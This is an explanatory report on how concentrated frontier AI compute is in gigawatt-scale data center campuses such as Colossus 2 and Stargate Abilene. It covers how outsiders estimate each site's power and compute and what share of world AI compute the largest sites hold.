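# Geographic concentration of frontier AI compute in gigawatt-scale campuses

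## What is a gigawatt AI campus, and what would count as concentration?

A gigawatt AI campus is a group of neighboring data center buildings, full of AI chips, that can draw about a billion watts of electricity. Seattle uses about that much on average. The first campuses this large began operating in 2026. Two of the best known are Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which SpaceXAI owns, and Stargate in Abilene, Texas, where OpenAI uses chips that the cloud company Oracle owns.

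It is an open question whether sites like these are taking a growing share of the world's AI computing or only growing along with everything else. A growing share would make AI computing more like oil, which flows from a few places, and less like a crop that thousands of smallholders grow. People ask because output from a few places is easier for a few people to control, and also easier for governments and the public to see and regulate. The visibility, at least, is well documented. A large AI data center's cooling equipment has to stand outdoors, and Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* shows how plainly it appears in satellite images. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates the size of such sites from images, building permits and company statements.

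### From a chip to a campus

Most AI chips are graphics processing units, or GPUs, which do many simple calculations at once. NVIDIA sells the most widely used ones, while Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, called TPU and Trainium. "AI compute" means the calculating capacity of chips like these. The term excludes ordinary processors that store files or serve web pages, even in the same building. Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses the term the same way.

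Chips that work on one problem exchange data constantly and need to sit close together, so engineers mount them in racks, cabinets about the size of a fridge. NVIDIA's GB300 NVL72, a current rack, holds 72 GPUs and 36 general-purpose processors. Lenovo lists 136 kilowatts for its version, of which 118 are liquid-cooled and 18 are air-cooled. A rack in a data center without AI commonly uses about 10 kilowatts. Fans and air conditioning cannot remove that much heat from so small a space, so a liquid coolant flows through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to water, which carries it out of the building.

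A building holds several hundred racks. When two buildings at Stargate Abilene were operating, Epoch AI estimated the power available to their computing equipment at 206 megawatts (MW, or millions of watts), or 103 MW each. At Lenovo's figure for power per rack, with a 14% allowance for networking and other equipment, 103 MW is enough for about 660 racks, or close to 48,000 GPUs.

A campus, or site, is one or more such buildings. Epoch AI counts buildings as one site if they are near each other, usually within 10 km, and share an owner of the hardware or an operator of the facility, whether or not a network connects them. Neighbors with different owners count as different sites. For example, Epoch AI's researchers found Amazon and Microsoft data centers in and around one business park in New Albany, Ohio, while looking for part of a Meta campus. A regional power failure could affect all three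 companies at once, but their facilities would still count as separate sites.

### What a gigawatt measures

A gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts. It measures power, the rate at which energy is used. Seattle uses around 9 million megawatt-hours of electricity a year, an average of about 1 GW. Its peak is about 1.7 GW, according to Ostrovsky's *What you need to know about AI energy use* (2026). Los Angeles averaged around 2.4 GW in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Microsoft’s Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025).

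The power figure given for a campus is normally its capacity, the most it can draw. AI data centers typically average 60 to 80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance, so a 1 GW campus would use somewhat less electricity over a year than Seattle does.

A campus's gigawatt figure can also refer to either IT power or facility power. IT power is the capacity available to the servers, network and storage. Facility power adds cooling, lighting and other overheads, and is typically 20 to 50% higher. When Epoch AI has no better evidence, it estimates facility power by multiplying IT power by 1.2 for hyperscalers (companies such as Google and Amazon that own very large computing fleets) and by 1.4 for everyone else. The two Abilene buildings with 206 MW of IT power had 288 MW of facility power, a ratio of 1.4. The whole Abilene campus has since reached 824 MW of IT power, which at the same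 ratio means about 1.15 GW of facility power. That makes it a gigawatt campus by facility power but not by IT power, so comparisons between sites have to use the same measure.

### Training, inference and the H100-equivalent

Companies use these chips for two kinds of work, training and inference. Training produces or improves a model by adjusting it to patterns in a large body of data. Inference runs the finished model to answer a request or do a task. Ostrovsky estimates that training a recent frontier model, meaning one of the most capable, takes around 10^26 calculations, and that a chatbot's answer takes roughly 10^14. One training run therefore takes about as many calculations as a trillion answers. The final training run is only a small part of the compute used in development, because companies use many times as much on experiments and on models they never release.

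Training and inference place different constraints on where chips can be located. A training run is one large job whose chips have to keep exchanging results, while inference requests are mostly independent, so machines in different places can answer them. The same campus can do both, however, and we can't tell from its size alone how much of it is used for each.

Analysts usually count chips of different makes in H100-equivalents (H100e), named after the NVIDIA H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. To convert a group of identical chips to H100e, Epoch AI divides the peak number of 8-bit operations one chip can perform each second by the H100's figure, then multiplies by the number of chips. An 8-bit operation is arithmetic on short, fairly imprecise numbers. Leading developers now widely use this arithmetic for both training and inference.

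For example, Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)* lists a peak of 4,614 trillion 8-bit operations per second for each seventh-generation TPU, about 2.3 times the H100's 1,979 trillion. One million of these TPUs therefore count as about 2.3 million H100e.

H100e is a rough unit because it is based on chip specifications, which real performance can fall short of, and leaves out how much memory a chip has and how fast it exchanges data with its neighbors. But unlike power, it accounts for differences in how much chips calculate per watt. For example, Stargate Abilene has about a quarter more compute than the campus Amazon built for the developer Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, with about a fifth less IT power. Ranking sites by gigawatts can therefore produce a different order than ranking them by H100e.

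### Four meanings of concentration

People use "concentration" to mean at least four things: the absolute size of the largest site, its share of the world's AI compute, the number of sites that could do frontier work, and the number of companies in control. These can move in opposite directions. A hypothetical world with only ten AI sites, A to J, and compute measured in arbitrary units makes them easier to tell apart.

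| Site | Compute, year 1 | Share, year 1 | Compute, year 2 | Share, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20% | 60 | 15% |
| B and C, each | 15 | 15% | 50 | 12.5% |
| D, E and F, each | 10 | 10% | 40 | 10% |
| G, H, I and J, each | 5 | 5% | 30 | 7.5% |
| World | 100 | 100% | 400 | 100% |

Site A triples in size between the two years. Someone who tracked only the largest site would see a new record and might conclude that compute was concentrating in one place. Epoch AI reports that the size of the largest real site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and headlines tend to focus on that figure. Absolute size does matter for the local power grid and for a developer that wants to do a very large training run in one place.

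Site share is the compute operating at one site divided by all the AI compute operating in the world. A's share falls from 20% to 15% because the other nine sites together grow more than fourfold while A only triples. Counting only operating compute affects the result. If chips with another 100 units of compute had been sold but not yet installed in year 2, A would hold 12% of the compute in all chips sold and 15% of operating compute.

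A single site can be unusual, so the top-five share adds up the shares of the five largest sites. It is 70% in year 1 (20 + 15 + 15 + 10 + 10) and 60% in year 2 (15 + 12.5 + 12.5 + 10 + 10).

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI, includes every site. Economists use it to measure how much a few firms dominate a market, by squaring each firm's percentage share and adding the results. The same arithmetic works for sites. In year 1 the sum is 20² + 2 × 15² + 3 × 10² + 4 × 5², or 1,250. In year 2 it is 15² + 2 × 12.5² + 3 × 10² + 4 × 7.5², or about 1,063. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized sites that would be just as concentrated, which is eight for year 1 and about 9.4 for year 2.

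Squaring each site's share gives large sites most of the weight. A site with 10% of the world's compute adds 100 points to the index, while ten sites with 1% each add 10 points in total. Missing some small data centers, which are the hardest to find, therefore barely changes the index as long as the world total is right.

The index runs from near 0 to 10,000, the score when one firm or site has everything. According to the Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*, the US competition authorities generally consider a market moderately concentrated between 1,000 and 1,800 points and highly concentrated above that. Those thresholds concern firms' power over a market and have no obvious meaning for sites. Ten equal sites would score 1,000, the bottom of the moderate range. For geography, the index is more useful for comparing one year with another than for judging how concentrated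 compute is in any one year.

All three measures fall in the invented world, but the number of sites that could do frontier work need not rise, because it depends on how much compute that work requires. Suppose a frontier training run needs 15 units in year 1, and only sites A, B and C are large enough. If the requirement grows to 60 units in year 2, only A is large enough, even though its share of total compute has shrunk. If the requirement grows to 40 instead, six sites are large enough. This count assumes that a run has to fit inside one site, which isn't true for a company that can link two of its sites for a single run.

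Control of compute can be more or less concentrated than its location. Suppose that in year 2 one company owns A, D, E, G and H, and another owns the rest, so each has exactly half of the world's compute. The HHI for sites is still about 1,063, but for companies it is 5,000. Conversely, several companies can own chips inside one very large campus.

It is also not always clear which company to count. One firm may operate the buildings, another own the chips and a third use them, and their contracts are often secret. SpaceXAI owns Colossus 1, an older and smaller site in Memphis, but agreed to rent all of it to Anthropic, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) recounts. Cloud customers may be far from the chips they use, so *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) warns against inferring a system's user from its location.

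Which meaning of concentration matters most depends on the concern. A government that wants to inspect AI compute, or an enemy that wants to destroy it, has to deal with physical places, so each site's share of compute is the relevant figure. A business that fears depending on a single supplier will care more about each company's share, wherever its buildings are.

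## How large are the biggest campuses, and how is it known?

The largest AI campus at the end of November 2026 was Colossus 2, which Epoch AI estimates had about 1,246 MW of IT power and as much compute as nearly 1.5 million H100s. Companies announce large round numbers for planned campuses but rarely publish how much of a campus is running on a given day, so outsiders like Epoch AI have to estimate it. A few of these outside estimates have been badly wrong.

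### Finding a site and measuring its cooling

Leads on a campus's location come from company announcements, news stories, social media and commercial databases, and they often identify only the county. For example, after the press reported that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI's researchers searched satellite images of the county for large areas of freshly cleared land. They found buildings on one of these areas and recognized the design from an Amazon campus in Indiana they had already studied.

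From above, a data center can look like a warehouse or a factory, but three features together distinguish it. It has rectangular cooling units with fans on top, either around the building or on its roof. A row of backup generators, usually diesel, runs along its side. It also has an electrical substation nearby, which in the US looks like a gray slab covered with boxes and cables.

Researchers use images from the Sentinel-2 satellite, which are coarse but free and frequent, to date the clearing of land or the completion of a roof. To count cooling fans, they need commercial images in which each pixel covers 30 centimeters or less. Drones with infrared cameras can help show whether a building that looks finished is running.

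Local permits provide some details that images can't show. A data center with diesel generators normally needs an air quality permit, and the application lists the number of generators and how much power each can supply. Developers often choose enough generators to carry the whole site at its peak, so their total capacity is a rough guide to the site's. This method is becoming less reliable because the largest AI sites increasingly have much less backup power than they would need at full load. The applications can also include blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the owner's name, but some local governments put none of this online.

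Cooling equipment is the main clue to power. Almost all the electricity that goes into a computer comes out as heat, so a site can't run more computers than it can cool. Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and built a statistical model that predicts how much heat a unit can remove from its type, its floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans. The estimate for a site then takes two steps:

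IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

Peak power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of facility power to IT power, usually 1.2 or 1.4. The cooling equipment also removes heat from power supplies and lighting, and the cooling overhead corrects for this. This overhead is between 1 and the peak PUE, so for a company like Google, with a peak PUE of 1.2, the correction lowers the result by at most a sixth.

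A Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, can be used to check the model. An aerial image shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, from which the model predicts a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, about 30 MW per tower. A permit document lists the capacity as 144,480 gallons of water per minute. The industry's standard conversion counts three gallons per minute as one cooling tower ton, so the towers have 48,160 tons of capacity. Each ton removes 15,000 British thermal units of heat an hour, or 4,396 watts, for a total of 211.7 MW, within 1% of the estimate from the image.

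### From power to chips, and back

When a company discloses how many chips it has installed, Epoch AI can estimate power more reliably than by counting fans:

IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14

Server power per chip includes the chip's share of the power used by other parts of its server, such as processors and memory. The factor of 1.14 adds the usual 14% for networking and other equipment.

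For example, SpaceX, which SpaceXAI belongs to, reported that the first stage of Colossus 2 had about 110,000 NVIDIA GB200 processors and about 210 MW of "compute power". The figures come from its S-1, the document a US company files before it sells shares to the public. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* takes "compute power" to mean server power and multiplies it by 1.14 to get 239 MW of IT power. Each processor counts as roughly 2.5 H100e, so the stage had about 278,000 H100e. A satellite image from a few weeks earlier showed 121 air-cooled chillers, enough for about 200 MW, so the two methods roughly agree.

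Even a disclosed chip count can be misread. A GB200 is technically a module with two GPUs, but a company that reports 50,000 GB200s usually means 50,000 GPUs, so counting two GPUs per GB200 would usually overstate the site's compute by a factor of two. NVIDIA's data sheets can cause another twofold error because they normally quote the speed a chip reaches with "sparsity", a shortcut that skips some of the arithmetic. Most frontier training runs don't appear to use it, so Epoch AI halves those figures.

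People outside the company usually don't know which chips a site contains. The researchers therefore estimate the number of chips from the power figure and infer the type from what the owner was buying about three months before the building opened. For instance, they assume that a Microsoft site running by the second quarter of 2025 has NVIDIA B200s. Any error in the power figure carries over to the compute estimate, and a wrong guess about the chips can add to that error.

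### How far off the estimates can be

For Stargate Abilene, Epoch AI had six power estimates, some reported directly and others derived from the cooling and chip models. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW of facility power for one building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. Across all eight buildings, the full range implies a total of 1.1 to 1.5 GW.

Epoch AI expects about 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If it estimates 1,000 MW for a site, the true figure is probably between about 710 and 1,400 MW. For compute, it uses a factor of 1.3 at the record-setting sites, which it has studied most closely, and 1.5 elsewhere.

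These error rates are partly a matter of judgment. Going by manufacturers' specifications, the cooling model could be off by a factor of two in either direction, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. At sites where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, the model's results were closer, at between 77% and 118% of that figure. But this isn't an independent test, because the researchers had used the same figures to help adjust the model after larger errors at first.

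The largest mistakes come from misidentifying equipment. When the researchers first analyzed a building at Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, the model estimated 1.5 GW, which was implausible for a building of that size. They had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers, which remove far more heat for their size. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now lists the building at 369 MW.

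Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, so the cooling model doesn't cover them. For Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, one of the largest in the world, Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* relies instead on permits, press reports and the time that earlier buildings took to open. In October 2025 the head of Amazon's cloud business said in an interview that about 500,000 Trainium2 chips were running in Indiana, which fits Epoch AI's count of seven buildings open since June.

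Opening dates are also uncertain, because satellite images can show that a building is finished but not whether the server racks inside are installed. Epoch AI expects 80% of its dates to be within three months of the actual date for record-setting sites and within six months for others.

### The five largest sites

On November 30, 2026, Epoch AI's database covered 99 sites, which is only part of the world's AI compute but probably includes nearly all of the largest campuses. These five had the most compute:

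| Site | Chip owner | IT power (MW) | Compute (H100e) | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 1,180 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 | 770,000 | 1,140 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 | 1,210 |

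New Carlisle ranks second by power but third by compute because its Trainium2 chips do about a third less computation per watt than the NVIDIA chips at the other four sites.

The table's order is less certain than it looks, because Prometheus and Fairwater Atlanta are only 1,000 H100e apart, far less than the error in either estimate. The evidence for Prometheus is also weaker. Meta has spread that campus over ordinary buildings, rented space and weatherproof tents, some of which depend on two new gas power plants. Infrared drone video from August 31, 2026 showed that four of the six tents beside one plant were operating, along with a little over two thirds of that plant's turbine capacity. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* put the campus at 471 MW and 536,000 H100e on that date. The table's 676 MW assumes that both plants were fully running by November 30. In early September, the other plant's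 turbines were installed but not yet operating. If the plants were late, Prometheus is well behind Fairwater Atlanta, which has been at its present size since at least July according to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta*.

On November 6, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* listed New Carlisle first at 1,037 MW and Colossus 2 second at 946 MW. By November 30, Epoch AI had raised its figure for Colossus 2 by 300 MW and left New Carlisle's unchanged, which moved Colossus 2 into first place.

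Neither ranking was secure. New Carlisle's earlier lead depended on two buildings, totaling 127 MW, that Epoch AI assumed had opened on October 19. The last high-resolution image, from June, showed them with roofs but with generators and cooling still under construction. Epoch AI used a rule of thumb that a building opens five months after its roof is complete, then added four months for the unfinished equipment. Colossus 2's current lead is about 20%, which is also well within a factor of 1.4. However, Colossus 2 was ahead in compute at both dates, and those estimates draw on chip counts that the companies disclosed.

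### How Colossus grew

xAI, now SpaceXAI, built Colossus in a Memphis building that had belonged to the appliance maker Electrolux. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* dates the start of work to April 24, 2024, when a new road appeared on the site. By September 2, the building had 139 MW of IT power and 100,000 H100e. In February 2025 it had 200,000 chips, of which 150,000 were H100s and 50,000 were H200s, a newer version with more memory. Another 30,000 B200s in July brought it to 276,000 H100e and 340 MW.

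In September 2025, satellite images showed that the company had removed some of its air-cooled chillers and was adding cooling towers. A new substation did not yet appear to be connected to the building. Epoch AI therefore lowered its estimate to 268 MW, then restored the earlier figure in November, when the substation was due to start supplying power. The lower estimate reflected changes in visible equipment, and outsiders could not see whether any chips were switched off. When Anthropic agreed to rent the site in May 2026, it put the capacity at more than 300 MW and over 220,000 GPUs. This was close to the outside estimate of 340 MW and to earlier reports that added up to 230,000 GPUs.

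At Colossus 2, SpaceXAI began clearing land next to an existing building in February 2025 and had the first 110,000 processors running by October. A second group of 110,000 was running by April 2026, bringing the total to 490 MW. The S-1 filing described a further expansion by at least 220,000 processors, which Epoch AI concluded SpaceXAI had completed by June 15, 2026. The chip formula gives 946 MW for that date, while the visible cooling equipment could support about 850 MW and the power equipment about 900 MW. The three estimates are within about 11% of one another.

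Until late 2026, most of Colossus 2's electricity came from gas turbines just across the state line in Mississippi. On November 29, Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, announced that the company was connecting the site to the Tennessee Valley Authority's grid for "almost a gigawatt of additional power" (Faisal, 2026, *SpaceX's Colossus 2 Is Plugging Into the TVA Grid*). A grid connection lets the site draw more power, but the site may not have the chips to use it. In August, Epoch AI projected that Colossus 2 would reach 1,531 MW of IT power in February 2027, once a third building is complete.

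### How Abilene grew

The developer Crusoe started from bare ground at Abilene. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* reports that land clearing for the first two of eight buildings had begun by May 31, 2024. Oracle began delivering racks of chips in June 2025, and the first building was running by late September, about 16 months after work began. It had 103 MW of IT power and 127,000 H100 equivalents. A second building of the same size followed around December 24.

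On April 17, 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) put the campus's facility power too high, at 0.6 GW from four operating buildings. On April 22, Oracle posted that 200 MW was operational at Abilene, which matches the IT power of two buildings. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records a correction that same day, which cut the estimate of facility power to about 300 MW and moved the expected opening of the last two buildings from July to November.

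The third and fourth buildings had looked complete in a satellite image from March 24, but fewer cars were parked beside them than beside the first two, which hinted that they weren't running yet. After Oracle's post, Epoch AI allowed another month and settled on May 23 as their opening date.

Oracle executive Clay Magouyrk gave better evidence on September 10, when he told investors that the company had delivered six of the eight buildings, totaling 618 MW, to its customer. The total is exactly six times 103 MW, so it supports the figure for each building as well as the count.

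No such confirmation exists for the last two buildings, which account for a quarter of the 824 MW in the table. The researchers estimated their opening date of November 1 by comparing the eighth building with the third. In March the eighth looked about as far along as the third had the previous September, and the researchers expected the third to take seven months from that point. They later moved the third building's opening to May, which makes eight months and would put the eighth building's opening in late November. The campus probably reached 824 MW by November 30, but not long before.

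### How fast the record has grown

In August 2024, a Google campus in Papillion, Nebraska, had the most compute of any site, with 80,000 H100e. Colossus 1 overtook it within a month. New Carlisle took the lead in June 2025 with 300,000 H100e. Fairwater Atlanta passed it in October with 370,000, but New Carlisle regained the lead in December. *The record for computing capacity in a single data center has doubled* (Cottier, 2026) fits an exponential curve to ten such records up to May 2026 and finds that the record grew by a factor of 3.3 a year, doubling every seven months.

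The trend is uncertain because it is based on only ten points, each of which is an estimate. Cottier ran 1,000 simulations that randomly changed the sizes and dates by plausible amounts, and most gave growth of 2.3 to 5.1 times a year.

Epoch AI's revisions also removed two of the ten records, both held by Prometheus. The June data put that campus in the lead with 490,000 H100e in February 2026 and 760,000 in May. Epoch AI now thinks it had only 419,000 from January until late August, less than New Carlisle had throughout that period. The record still grew nearly fifteenfold in 27 months, from 100,000 H100e at Colossus 1 in September 2024 to 1,475,000 at Colossus 2 in November 2026. That is again a doubling about every seven months.

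Power has grown more slowly. Epoch AI found that the record for IT power doubled every 10 months between August 2024 and June 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 8 to 13 months. This trend is based on just six records, and in two of them New Carlisle broke its own record. Including Colossus 2's latest figure, the record rose from 237 MW to 1,246 MW in 28 months, and the growth between those two endpoints alone works out to a doubling roughly every 12 months.

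The two rates differ mainly because newer chips do more calculation per watt. If compute grows 3.3-fold a year and power 2.3-fold, compute per watt grows about 1.4-fold. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found the same pattern before the current boom, from 2019 to 2025. The performance of leading systems doubled every nine months and their power needs about every year. Performance per watt improved 1.34-fold a year, almost entirely because chips became more efficient.

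The choice of starting point also has some effect. Papillion held the power record in August 2024 with 237 MW, but it had only about 340 H100e per megawatt. Colossus 1 took the compute record from it in September with just 139 MW because it had about 720 H100e per megawatt. The power record therefore started from a higher base, and no site broke it until February 2025. Colossus 2 now has about 1,180 H100e per megawatt.

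Growth in power may be about to slow. Epoch AI identified five expansions or new sites that would set further power records by May 2028, but the three due in 2028 would each have only about half the power that the trend predicts. A curve that allows the growth rate to change puts growth after mid-2026 at 1.5-fold a year, or a doubling every 20 months. Epoch AI calls this weak evidence of a slowdown. One reason for caution is that its database includes a planned site only once construction has started. The campuses it covered in late 2025 were expected to take from 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1 GW, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). A fast project that begins in early 2027 could therefore still set a record in 2028.

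### Planned capacity, and how plans slip

Some of the largest names in the news have little or nothing running. All the figures below are for IT power.

| Site | Operating | Current projection | Earlier projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairwater Wisconsin (Microsoft) | 369 MW | 2,263 MW in May 2028 | Complete by September 2027 |
| Hyperion, Louisiana (Meta) | 0 | 1,117 MW at the end of 2028, 2,064 MW at the end of 2029 | 1,676 MW in January 2028 |
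| Stargate New Mexico (Oracle, for OpenAI) | 0 | 1,750 MW at the end of 2028 | Complete in the last quarter of 2028 |

Epoch AI now expects Fairwater Wisconsin to be smaller and to finish later than it previously projected. In November 2025, it expected the campus to have 3.3 GW of facility power by late 2027. The current projection is 2,263 MW of IT power, or about 2.7 GW of facility power at Microsoft's usual ratio between the two. The design has also changed since November. A satellite image from May 2026 showed that builders had regraded part of the land for nine new buildings, which Epoch AI assumes will take two years from then to finish.

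At Hyperion, the buildings are well ahead of the power supply. Three were complete in September 2026, and their cooling was almost finished. But Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* projects that the campus won't open until two neighboring gas plants do, and the utility Entergy Louisiana plans to have those plants running by the end of 2028. The ranking from November 6 did not yet include this delay. It had 1,632 MW operating in 2028, while the page from November 27 has 1,117 MW by the end of that year and the rest a year later.

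The announced size is much larger than either figure. Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project* gives the expanded campus 5 GW of IT capacity, more than twice what Epoch AI projects for the end of 2029. The 5 GW and 2 GW figures don't necessarily conflict, because an announcement can describe a final size without giving a date. SiliconANGLE's *Meta boosts investment in Hyperion data center campus to $50B+* (2026) puts the budget at over $10 billion in late 2024, $27 billion in 2025 and over $50 billion in July 2026.

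The completion date for Stargate New Mexico is partly a guess about delay. A stormwater permit lists construction as ending at the end of 2027. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* adds a year, to be conservative and because no building had a finished roof in June 2026. Plans can also shrink after construction starts. Epoch AI reported that OpenAI had intended to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW of facility power but decided to put the extra capacity elsewhere, and Microsoft took the site next door.

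Older forecasts give some idea of how much to trust the current ones. In November 2025, Epoch AI named the months in which five sites would probably pass 1 GW of facility power. Its later estimates of IT power, converted at the usual ratios, show how those forecasts turned out:

| Site | Forecast for 1 GW | Estimated outcome |
|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | March 2026 |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | June 2026 |
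| Fairwater Atlanta | March 2026 (borderline) | About 0.76 GW in November 2026 |
| Prometheus | May 2026 | About 0.81 GW in November 2026 |
| Stargate Abilene | July 2026 | November 2026 |

All five sites were late or still short of the mark, but Epoch AI's compute forecast for the largest, Colossus 2, was close. Epoch AI expected 1.4 million H100e in 2026, and the site had 1.475 million by the end of November.

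Shorter-term forecasts slipped too. In data published in June 2026, Epoch AI projected that a campus in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, would have 990,000 H100e by November 15. That would have ranked third in the world on November 30, but the campus wasn't among the top five. Epoch AI also projected that New Carlisle would reach 820,000 H100e in June, which it now dates to October. Colossus 2 was an exception, reaching 1.1 million H100e about two weeks before the projected date of July 1.

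Company targets can far exceed anything in these projections. SpaceX aims to build about 13 GW of data center capacity in 2027, according to *Elon Is Doing It Again* (Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2026). For comparison, the 99 sites in Epoch AI's database had a combined 15.7 GW of IT power in November 2026. Knuhtsen and colleagues consider the target possible and have identified more than 9 GW of capacity that could count toward it. As of early November 2026, 3.6 GW was under construction across several sites.

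## What share of the world's AI compute is in the largest sites?

Colossus 2 had about 4% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of November 2026, and the five largest sites together had about 13%. Colossus 2's share could be anywhere from 3% to 7%, and the top-five share from 9% to 23%. These ranges are wide mostly because nobody knows the world total precisely. Both shares have probably risen from about 2% and 7% at the end of 2024.

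### The world total

Epoch AI estimates the world's AI compute from chip sales, because nobody can count every AI chip by looking at buildings. It uses company accounts, analysts' estimates and media reports to estimate how many AI chips NVIDIA, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have delivered, then converts the totals to H100e. The count is a little too low because it leaves out smaller chip makers, but this is partly offset because it never subtracts retired chips. Most of the estimates for particular chips could be off by a factor of 1.5 in either direction. The NVIDIA figures are the most reliable and the Amazon figures the least.

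Some of the chips in this count aren't running yet. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that it took about three months to install new hardware, and by late 2025 it said "within weeks". But NVIDIA can record a sale before a cloud company receives the chips, for example when it sells them to a server manufacturer. Epoch AI estimated that about 20 million H100e had been sold by the end of 2025. About 16 million of those were running by then if chips start working one quarter after their sale, or about 12 million if they take two quarters.

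For late 2026, the world total can be worked back from the sites. On December 3, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's deployed AI compute, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The 99 sites in the database had 15.7 GW of IT power. To convert that to compute, we need the average H100e per megawatt. Globaia (2026), which republishes the database, had totals of 13.9 million H100e and 13.3 GW in early September, or about 1,050 H100e per megawatt. The rest is arithmetic:

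Tracked compute = 15,700 MW × 1,050 H100e per MW = 16.5 million H100e

World compute = 16.5 million ÷ 0.46 = about 36 million H100e

The ends of the confidence interval give world totals of 21 million and 55 million.

Sales growth provides a rough check on the estimate of 36 million H100e. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's compute capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a year, or about 2.4-fold in 11 months. Applying that growth to the compute operating at the end of 2025 gives about 40 million H100e at the end of November 2026 with a one-quarter lag, and about 30 million with a two-quarter lag. The estimate is between the two. The check isn't fully independent, because the coverage figure also relies on chip sales, but it suggests that the extremes of 21 million and 55 million are unlikely.

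Even the largest campus is small compared with these totals. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped chips with about 2 million H100e of compute, more than Colossus 2, which has less than 1.5 million.

### The shares in November 2026

The five largest sites had 4.85 million H100e between them, or 29% of the compute in the database. If the database covers 46% of the world's AI compute, these sites had about 13% of the world total. They also had 4.42 GW of the database's 15.7 GW of power capacity, or about 28%.

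| Measure | Share of tracked sites | World share at 30% coverage | At 46% | At 79% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, by compute | 8.9% | 2.7% | 4.1% | 7.1% |
| Five largest, by compute | 29.4% | 8.8% | 13.5% | 23.2% |
| Colossus 2, by power | 7.9% | 2.4% | 3.7% | 6.3% |
| Five largest, by power | 28.1% | 8.4% | 12.9% | 22.2% |

Epoch AI's coverage estimate is for compute, so using it for the power rows requires the extra assumption that sites outside the database get as much compute from each megawatt as those inside it. They probably get less, because the database focuses on newer sites with newer chips. In that case the rest of the world uses more power than estimated, and the power shares are a little too high. The compute rows depend on Globaia's ratio from September instead. If newer chips had raised the average by 10% since then, the top-five share would be 12.3% rather than 13.5%.

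Errors in the size of a single site affect the top-five share less than uncertainty about coverage does. For instance, if the gas plants at Prometheus were late and the site still had its August capacity of 536,000 H100e, a Google site in Pryor, Oklahoma, with 637,000 H100e would replace it in the top five, and the share would fall only to 13.1%.

The largest site's share is more sensitive to revisions. One update to Epoch AI's page raised its estimate for Colossus 2 by a third, from 1,112,000 H100e earlier in November to 1,475,000. Against the same world total, that raises the site's estimated share from 3.1% to 4.1%.

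Even at the top of the range, the five largest campuses hold less than a quarter of the world's AI compute. Ownership is much more concentrated, and five hyperscalers held 71% of that compute at the end of 2025.

### Where the rest of the compute is

If the world total is 36 million H100e, about 19 million are at sites that aren't in the database. Many of these sites are probably small, since Epoch AI generally includes a US site only if it will have at least about 100 MW of IT power when complete, though it accepts smaller sites in other countries. At the database's average compute per megawatt, 19 million H100e would fill about 185 sites of 100 MW each.

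The database includes a few small sites that suggest what the missing ones are like. Two buildings at a Microsoft data center in San Antonio, Texas, together have 47 MW of power and about 45,000 H100e of compute. Colossus 2 has as much compute as 33 such pairs, and it would take about 430 pairs to hold the 19 million H100e. In Dalton, Georgia, Core Scientific rebuilt an existing data center to house 12,750 NVIDIA B300 chips for CoreWeave, with 28 MW of power. CoreWeave also has about 20,000 B200s in a 42 MW building in Norway.

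Small sites are hard to find and hard to measure. SpaceXAI has 11,000 H100s and about 1,450 older A100s in a building it shares with other tenants in Atlanta. The chips use about 17 MW, but the building's cooling equipment serves every tenant, so counting fans would not reveal SpaceXAI's share of the cooling. Business Insider reported the chip counts from documents submitted to a local development authority. Satellite images of a Firmus data center in Melbourne, Australia, show more than enough cooling for the 18,400 GPUs the company has announced. Globaia's copy of the database counts only the announced GPUs, so any others at the site are part of the uncounted compute.

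There must be many more sites like these. Epoch AI also keeps an older database of GPU clusters, drawn mainly from company disclosures and press reports. It contains over 500 clusters and supercomputers, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

The database also leaves out most sites that opened before 2024. Their original chips can't explain much of the gap, because Epoch AI's quarterly estimates add up to only about 1.6 million H100e for all the chips sold in 2022 and 2023, under 5% of the present world total. But owners can put new chips in old buildings, so the database could be missing a large site that was upgraded this way.

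A very large campus could also have escaped notice, most likely outside the United States, but adding one with a million H100e would raise the top-five share only from 13.5% to about 14.2%.

### How many equal sites would be as concentrated

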